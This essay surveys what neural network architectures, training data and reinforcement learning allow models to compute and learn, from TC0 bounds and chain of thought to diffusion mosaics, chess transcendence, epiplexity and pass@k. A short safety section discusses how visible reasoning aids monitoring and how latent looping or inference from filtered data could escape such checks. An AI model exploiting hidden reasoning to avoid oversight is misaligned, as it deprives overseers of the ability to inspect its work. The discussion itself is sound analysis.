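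Transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the text, have an unconditional limit. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, they stay within AC0, a weaker class whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether more than half of their inputs are ones. The precision matters because an even average over n tokens gives each token a share of 1/n, which eventually becomes too small to store in a fixed number of bits as n grows.

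Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but one could probably still take a majority vote among twenty items. The theorems concern what happens as the input length n grows without bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. A model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a big enough table could hold all the answers. The theorems also exclude only exact solutions, so they don't by themselves rule out a model that is right 99% of the time. They no longer apply once the model can read its own output.

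### How written steps raise the limit

Chatbots take their own output as input and run through all their layers again for each new token, so a model that writes out its reasoning gets more steps in sequence. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists a thousand swaps. A model that answers immediately must work out the combined effect of all the swaps in one pass. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, each pass needs only the last position and the next swap.

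The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. With about log n steps (roughly ten for an input of 1,000 tokens), a log-precision transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in linear time, but none that need much more than n² time. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, including the linear equations from the table. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) established several of these bounds and notes that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

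If the number of steps has no limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a controller with a fixed number of states and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how written text can replace the tape. The tokens record the symbols that the machine writes and the movements of its head. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all the movements, which gives the head's position. It then finds the latest earlier step at that position and reads the symbol written there. Many older proofs relied on simplified attention or unlimited precision, but the survey lists a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues for softmax attention with log precision.

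Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that extra written steps always help transformers in principle. For any r of at least n and any ε above zero, transformers can solve more problems with a number of steps proportional to r^(1+ε) than with a number proportional to r, and they can still solve all the same ones. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n.

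The proof combines known results. A Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's t written steps in at most about t³ steps of its own, and a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in about t written steps. By a classical theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. A transformer can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t.

To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the end of the input with meaningless symbols, so the same number of steps becomes a smaller budget relative to the input's length. If a slightly larger budget never helped, they could repeat the padding to show that a much larger budget didn't help either, which contradicts the result for t and t⁹.

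Unlike the exclusions in the table, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it does assume log precision and a simplified form of attention. It doesn't identify an everyday task that needs the extra steps. Other work identifies particular algorithmic problems that do, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 study in which Bavandpour and colleagues calculate how many written steps several of these problems require.

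A model can take the extra steps without writing words. A looped transformer passes its hidden vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that looping can do everything that deterministic written reasoning can with the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows only as log n. More sequential steps therefore raise the limit, whether or not they produce readable text.

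### How external memory makes a universal computer

The theorems on written steps concern transformers whose weights a mathematician can choose freely. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) instead used an existing model, Google's 540-billion-weight Flan-U-PaLM. On its own, a deterministic model that reads a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory that could grow without limit and showed that the combined system can run any program.

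In each cycle, a small program fetches a prompt from memory, inserts a stored symbol and sends the text to the model. The model outputs instructions to store a 0 or a 1, move one place left or right, and load a particular prompt next. The program carries out these instructions. It does only simple text matching and counting, so that the decisions have to come from the model.

Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a small universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. The small machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, and one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 distinct cases. He ran the model at temperature zero on all 29, and every reply was correct. Since no other case can arise, this shows that the system will run any program correctly, provided that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

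He did not change any weights, and presumably nobody had trained the model to act as a computer's processor. But he reports that its behaviour was brittle. Other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to prompts with both an "if" and an "else" part.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory and the text-matching program. They let the text grow longer than the context window. The model reads a small part near the start and adds its output to the end, then the window moves forward by one symbol. The text becomes a queue of what the model has yet to read. They proved that 2,027 rules for what to write after each pair of symbols are enough for a universal computer, and found a prompt that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

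A sceptic could reply that the queue is still a memory outside the model, and that chatbots don't normally generate text this way. The method is also too slow to be practical. When the queue holds 1,000 symbols, moving the simulated machine's head one place to the right takes about a billion calls to the model.

Neither experiment shows a network exceeding its architecture. Each call to the model has the same limits as before, and the greater power comes from the loop and the memory around it. As with any physical computer, "universal" also assumes that the memory never runs out. (Universality makes some questions about a system's behaviour undecidable, too.)

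Programming agents can get the same computing power more easily. An agent with a command line can solve a system of linear equations by writing a short program and running it on the computer's processor, so the limits of a single pass through the transformer matter little for this task. We can therefore infer little about what the whole system can compute from the limits of the transformer alone.

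### When the limit holds only on paper

A proof about an architecture applies to a mathematical object, and the network running on a real computer may differ from it. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function such as ReLU between their layers, are a clear example. Mathematically, any number of these layers is equivalent to one weighted sum, but Jakob Foerster showed in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) that this equivalence can fail on real hardware.

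His network used a 32-bit number format in which the smallest ordinary number above zero is 2^−126, or about 10^−38. The format can also hold some smaller numbers, but the software had this feature switched off for most operations, so any smaller result became zero. Programmers call this underflow. Suppose we add 0.4 × 2^−126 and 0.5 × 2^−126, then multiply the sum by 2^126. The sum is too small to store, so the answer is 0. If we multiply each number by 2^126 before adding, the answer is 0.9. In exact arithmetic, both orders would give 0.9.

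Underflow acts as a nonlinear function between the layers because it sets small values to zero and keeps larger ones, much as ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. Foerster scaled the signals inside his network down into the range where underflow occurs, then scaled the final output back up.

Ordinary training could not use this, because the software computes gradients from formulas for exact arithmetic, which has no underflow. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights, run the real network with each, and shift the weights towards the changes that worked best. He tested both methods on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the linear network correctly classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images, compared with more than 99% and 96.7% with evolution strategies.

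The blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) describes a later experiment that also exploited rounding to train a network with a linear activation function. It adds that the same properties of computer arithmetic cause some of the variation between runs of a model. That variation is a practical worry for any proof that, like Schuurmans's, depends on the model always giving the same reply to the same input.

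In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported a similar case in hardware. He used an evolutionary search to configure a small part of a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart, scoring each candidate on the physical chip. The winning circuit included cells with no wired path to the output, yet it worked worse when he disabled them. It also worked worse on another part of the chip, which suggests that it relied on physical details that chip designers normally ignore.

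Foerster's network and Thompson's circuit exceeded the limits of simplified descriptions of the machines they ran on, but not the limits of the machines themselves. In both cases, the search tested candidates on the real machine. Relying on a proven limit therefore requires checking that the proof covers the number format and the hardware. Proofs about the behaviour of trained networks need the same check, because rounding errors matter there too.

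### What these limits are worth for safety

Architectural limits protect people best in narrow systems. A network with ten outputs, one for each digit, can misread a digit but cannot write an email. People want a general-purpose language model to be able to write anything, so its architecture protects them less.

The limits on computation give little protection either, because harmful outputs are often easy to compute. A command that deletes a company's files is only a few tokens long, and a model that has seen such commands can produce one without solving any hard problem. At best, the TC0 bound and similar results rule out exact solutions to hard problems on long inputs.

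The theorems may still help with monitoring. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, an ordinary transformer has to write down some of its working, which people can read. This only helps with tasks too long for a single pass, and the theorems don't establish where that point lies for a particular model or guarantee that a person will understand the working. Looped transformers would weaken the argument further, since their extra steps leave no text.

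The architecture rules out almost no text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible strings of 100 tokens. Plain softmax sampling gives each of them a positive probability, including every working piece of malicious code of that length. Even the handicapped token E has a good chance of appearing.

In practice, some of these probabilities are exactly zero. In Foerster's number format, a token that scores 90 points below the best one would have a probability of at most about 10^−39, which underflow turns into zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta also note that many systems narrow the candidates before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to p. In the five-token example, top-k sampling excludes E when k = 1 but not when k = 2. Whoever runs the model can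 change k and p, just as they can change the temperature.

A positive probability can also be too small to matter. If a model gives every token in a 100-token string a probability of 1 in 50,000, the string has a probability of about 10^−470, and nobody will ever see it. At 90% per token, the string appears about once in 38,000 attempts, which is often enough to matter for a service with millions of users. The same architecture allows both probabilities, and the weights determine which one the string gets.

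## What the training data allow a network to learn

A network learns its weights from examples, so people often say that it cannot go beyond its data. They may mean that it fails on inputs outside the region its examples cover, that it can't do better than the people who produced the examples, or that it can't contain information the examples lacked. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

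### Inputs outside the region of the examples

Suppose a network estimates house prices from floor area, and its training examples range from 50 to 200 square metres. Estimating the price of a 120-square-metre house is interpolation because its area falls within that range, while a 400-square-metre house requires extrapolation. When the network uses more than one measurement, researchers usually call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolation otherwise. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines the convex hull as the smallest convex set containing all the points. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

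In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that networks almost never interpolate on realistic data, contrary to the common view that they work well because they interpolate. The paper counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel, and a new point with that many coordinates is very unlikely to fall inside the hull.

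A rough calculation shows why. A new point must be outside the hull if any of its coordinates is higher or lower than in every example. With 1,000 examples, the chance of this is 2 in 1,001 for a single coordinate. With 3,000 independent coordinates, the chance that at least one is outside the examples' range is about 99.8%. Real pixels are not independent, which lowers the figure, but a point can also lie outside the hull when all its coordinates are within that range.

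Balestriero and colleagues cite a result for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, new points fall inside the convex hull of the training examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

They then tested real images from the MNIST digits, CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). As they kept more pixels of each image, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it was negligible long before they reached the full image. Because a network classifies images by features that it computes from the pixels, they repeated the test with the 512 features of a trained image network, using a few randomly chosen features at a time. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

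| Features kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Networks classify many of these images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will handle it. Their result refutes the claim that networks only interpolate, at least under this definition. But it comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not from any special ability of networks. A new photograph of a cat can lie outside the hull and still be very similar to the training photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

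### Straight lines beyond the data

Far from the training examples, a network's output depends heavily on its architecture. The ten-neuron network that approximated x² was far off at x = 10 because a ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a straight line once past its bend, and a sum of straight lines is straight, while x² keeps curving. Every ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its output eventually becomes straight in any direction.

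Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's predictions begin to follow nearly straight lines almost as soon as the training data end. They trained networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The fit was always above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. A straight line continued from that point gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. A real network's slope at x = 1 would differ a little, but its errors would grow in the same way.

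Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with two layers of weights. The slope of the output along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps of gradient descent. No real network meets these conditions, but experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates produced the same behaviour.

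In these experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did extrapolate linear functions when the training data covered every direction. The errors were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training or some inputs took only negative values. For example, a network trained only on houses with one bathroom cannot learn from that data how much a second bathroom adds to the price.

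How a network extrapolates depends on its architecture as well as its training data. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not. They also studied networks that work on graphs, for tasks such as finding shortest paths. An algorithm for this task repeatedly adds distances and picks the smallest total. If designers build the step of picking the smallest total into the architecture, the network only has to learn the additions, which are easier to extrapolate because they are linear. To do this, designers need to know something about the task.

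### New images from old patches

Image generators produce pictures that are far from anything in their training data, and researchers can explain how one kind, the diffusion model, does this. It is trained to remove random noise that software has added to images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a diffusion model would produce only copies of its training images if it met its training objective perfectly.

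At each step, the ideal calculation gives every training image a weight, which is the probability that this image lies beneath the noise. It then moves the noisy picture towards the training images in proportion to their weights:

change ∝ Σ weight × (training image − current picture)

Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set contains one black image (−1) and one white image (+1). The current value is 0.2, slightly closer to white. If we leave out a rescaling that real models use, white has a weight of 60% when the noise variance is 1, and 98% when it is 0.1. Moving towards white also raises white's weight at the next step. This feedback continues until the image is an exact copy of one training image.

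Any originality must therefore come from a failure to reach the objective. Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, meaning that the change to a pixel depends only on the patch around it. The second is translation symmetry, or equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible noise remover under each constraint.

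| Constraint | What the calculation compares | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole picture with whole training images | Copies of training images |
| Translation symmetry | The whole picture with training images shifted to any position | Shifted copies |
| Locality | Each patch with training patches from the same position | Mosaics of patches in their original positions |
| Both | Each patch with training patches from any position | Mosaics of patches in any position |

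Locality produces mosaics because distant parts of the picture don't affect each other within a step. One corner can move towards a patch of one training image while the opposite corner moves towards a patch of another. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process settles down, each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most closely matches the picture around that pixel.

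Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal calculation can return only those two images. Under locality, each pixel ends up black or white, matching the majority of the patch around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide. On a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, nearly five million arrangements of stripes qualify, as do many other patterns.

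Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with trained networks of two convolutional designs, the ResNet and the U-Net, on digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. The formulas use the training images directly and need no training. Given the same starting noise, the formulas and the networks produced very similar pictures. The median r² (1 is perfect agreement) was between about 0.9 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the network. However, the predictions depended partly on the networks being predicted, because Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size, which shrinks as generation goes on, in the trained networks.

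The formulas even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation that turns one area into a trouser leg uses no information about how many legs are forming elsewhere.

The match is weaker for networks that also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture. On 100 pictures from one such network, the formulas' predictions had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the calculation that only copies training images. The network often appeared to turn the mosaic that the formulas predicted into a coherent object. The theory is therefore incomplete for image generators that use attention.

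Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites work by Lukoianov and colleagues that traces it mainly to correlations in the training images rather than to the architecture. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a network that could use the whole picture may still learn to rely on a small area. One of Kamb and Ganguli's results fits this view. Their ResNet could use at most 17 by 17 pixels around each point in a step, but their U-Net could use the entire picture and still worked with small patches late in the process. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats explanations based on architecture and on training as complementary, since the architecture determines which functions are available and training selects one of them.

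On either account, these pictures are new, but they can be explained. The networks depart from the ideal solution to their training objective but stay within the limits of their architecture. Someone with the training images, the starting noise and the patch sizes can calculate roughly what picture a network will produce.

### Playing better than the players

A model that learns by imitating people can outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess to predict the next character of each game's written record. The models were not given the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from players rated up to 1,300 and a third from players rated up to 1,500.

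Zhang and colleagues then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500, though one passage of the paper puts the first nearer 1,450. The third model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

Suppose that a position has seven legal moves, and that the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, under the rule given earlier, it finds the best move 73% of the time. If it always takes the most likely move, it always finds the best one, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves and each of those is chosen less often than the best move.

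The model can also combine players with different strengths. Suppose one player always finds the best of ten moves in openings but moves at random in endgames, while another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move 55% of the time overall. In their combined games, the best move is played 55% of the time in every type of position, and each of the other nine is played 5% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move will therefore pick the best move every time.

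Zhang and colleagues prove that when a perfect imitator samples at temperature 1, its score equals the average of its experts' scores, so it can't outscore the best expert. Their proof assumes that every expert contributes equally to every kind of position.

Choosing the most common move also fails when people share the same mistake. If 30% of players choose the best move and 40% make the same tempting blunder, a model that takes the most common move will blunder every time and play worse than the people it learned from. A lack of variety may explain why the third chess model did not improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in the games of higher-rated groups. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred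 more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Even the successful models were far from perfect. For the model trained on players up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding an occasional disastrous move.

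*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to factual knowledge. Some of the researchers also worked on the chess study, so this isn't an independent replication. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on texts by simulated experts. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. As in chess, the improvement depended on a low temperature. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

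People's misconceptions are often shared, so Abreu and colleagues also examined experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% on the other's, so each is right half the time overall. If each writes 90% of the texts on their own subject, then 82% of the training text on either subject is correct (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that simply imitates this text is right more often overall than either expert, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because the two experts don't contribute equally to each subject.

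Both methods give answers that at least one expert already had. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model could go further by combining facts from different people. For example, one expert might know which company employs a certain person, and another might know which city the company is in. A model trained on both facts could name the city where the person's employer is based, although neither expert knew it.

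### Information that the data did not contain

The name of the city was new to both experts, but it followed from what they had written. Information theory has a strict rule about what can follow from data, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data people have collected, and Y anything computed from X, perhaps with the help of random numbers unrelated to W. Then

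I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve the information that the data hold about W or lose some of it, but never add to it.

For example, suppose a blurred photograph of a number plate leaves two readings equally likely. One bit of information is missing, and no processing of the photograph can supply it. A network may output a sharp image of the plate, but the image will show the wrong reading half the time.

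The same rule applies if X is the training data and Y is the trained weights. If nothing in the data bears on the result of a private coin toss, the weights can't hold the result. No architecture or learning procedure can remove this limit. An agent with tools can get around it by looking something up or running an experiment, which gives it more data.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can learn something new from computer-generated data and from their own reasoning, although people sometimes cite the data processing inequality to argue that they can't. The paper's reason is that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer learns nothing from being told that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. A person who has to work them out does learn something, and factoring a number hundreds of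 digits long can take too long with any known method on ordinary computers. Likewise, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a program that learns by playing against itself ends up with megabytes of chess knowledge in its weights.

Finzi and colleagues define a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

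|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures structure that the observer can learn. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all sequences as equally likely predicts them as well as any other program. All million bits remain unpredictable. A million alternating zeros and ones also have almost no epiplexity, but almost none of their bits are unpredictable. English text has more epiplexity, because a program that predicts it well has to include a lot of grammar and many facts.

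Under these definitions, a fixed calculation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A 128-bit seed contains at most 128 bits of information in the classical sense. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, the output has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as real coin tosses of the same length. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. There is almost nothing to learn from the output, so its epiplexity is close to zero.

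Their experiments with cellular automata show how calculation can also create structure. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The rules are equally short, but the results were very different:

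- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little structure to find.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model without enough computing power to run the rule 48 times can still make better predictions by learning how these patterns behave. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the intermediate rows. With enough computing power, these models suddenly did better than the others and their measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The models with less computing power had therefore learned a more complicated description than the rule that generated their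 data.

Models can also learn skills that the source of the data never used. A mystery writer may choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this problem with random sequences of eight symbols. A table of probabilities governed which symbol followed which, and the models saw only part of this table. The models learned to use the visible part and to estimate the missing part from the sequence itself, which the program that generated the sequences never did because it had the whole table.

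None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, which still rules out learning the result of the private coin toss. The inequality limits what the data imply, whereas epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can find in the data with its available computing power. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code.

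Epiplexity has weaknesses as a measure. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. Their faster method uses the area between the loss curve and its final level, and they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous. Their more rigorous method is usually two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide training directly. Data with high epiplexity contain a lot to learn, but it may not be useful. In one test, models trained on a harder arrangement of the same chess games acquired more structure and were then better at judging positions, but no better at solving puzzles.

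These results matter to developers who filter training data to keep a model from learning something. If they remove every document that mentions an isolated fact, such as a password, the model cannot learn it unless someone supplies it later. Filtering out descriptions of a dangerous method gives less protection if the remaining documents imply the method, because a model might combine them as in the example of the employer and the city. Whether a particular model will do so depends on its architecture, training and available computing power, and the developer may not be able to tell by reading the documents.

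## Whether a system can extend its own abilities

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from examples that developers supply. What it can learn this way depends partly on what it can already do, and researchers disagree about how far such training can extend its abilities.

### Learning Go without human games

The first versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating expert players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself.

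Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, the program looks ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that have worked well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The shares of simulations that went through each move become a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than the network's own. After the game, gradient descent reduces the loss

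(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss). The first term makes the network better at predicting winners, and the second moves its probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ small, by an amount that depends on the constant c.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the move's probability from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from a better network and can find improvements that the last one missed.

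After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

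The designers still supplied the rules, the scoring, the search method, the loss and the architecture, and decided how long to train. Some of these choices had large effects. In one comparison, a newer type of convolutional network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the move and value networks added about 600 more. The search also mattered after training. A larger version reached a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 with its network alone.

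AlphaGo Zero gained abilities that its random starting network lacked in practice. Strictly speaking, that network could already have played a brilliant game, because it gave every legal move some probability. But if a game has 200 moves, each chosen at random from about 250, the chance of any particular game is about 1 in 10^480. Training reached brilliant play through many small improvements. There was always something to learn from, because every game has a winner and even a very weak player wins about half its games against an equally weak opponent.

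### When there is no success to reward

A language model working on a hard mathematics problem may get no such help. *ReSyn* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method in which the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers.

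If one of 16 answers is correct, its reward is well above the average and training reinforces it. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so comparing them gives training nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups of 16, but one that succeeds 0.01% of the time will do so in only 0.16%. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this shortage of rewards is especially severe when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

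The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. In practice, researchers generate n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. They then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

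Training can improve pass@1 while making pass@k worse. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 70%.

### The dispute over language models

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested base models, and the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by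 about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results, and all left the models far from solving in one attempt everything the base model could solve in many. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

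*The Invisible Leash*, by Fang Wu and colleagues (2025), gives a theoretical reason for this. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward answers that the model produces, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. In their experiments, training usually raised accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), but given many attempts, the trained models lost access to more correct answers than they gained.

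A standard formula shows how strong this limit is. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the best possible result for a single question gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, the probability of a correct answer relative to the wrong ones is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. If correct answers started with a total probability of 1%, they end up with 99.6%. If they started with one in ten billion, they end up with about one in 450,000, which is still too rare to be useful.

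The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one question can help with another. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is one in ten billion. If training on easier questions raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model produces the whole solution about 35% of the time, even if it never did so during training.

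Two studies from 2025 support this possibility. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. They used about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, which they periodically reset. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k stayed flat or fell. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to an ordinary base model.

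*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, used a more controlled test. They first taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of text. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat it, so applying both to "ab" gives "baba". The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not have guessed what they did. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught the model to handle new combinations, including some that combined more functions than any in this training. Practising the functions one at a time did not have this effect, nor did imitating correct answers to the same combined problems.

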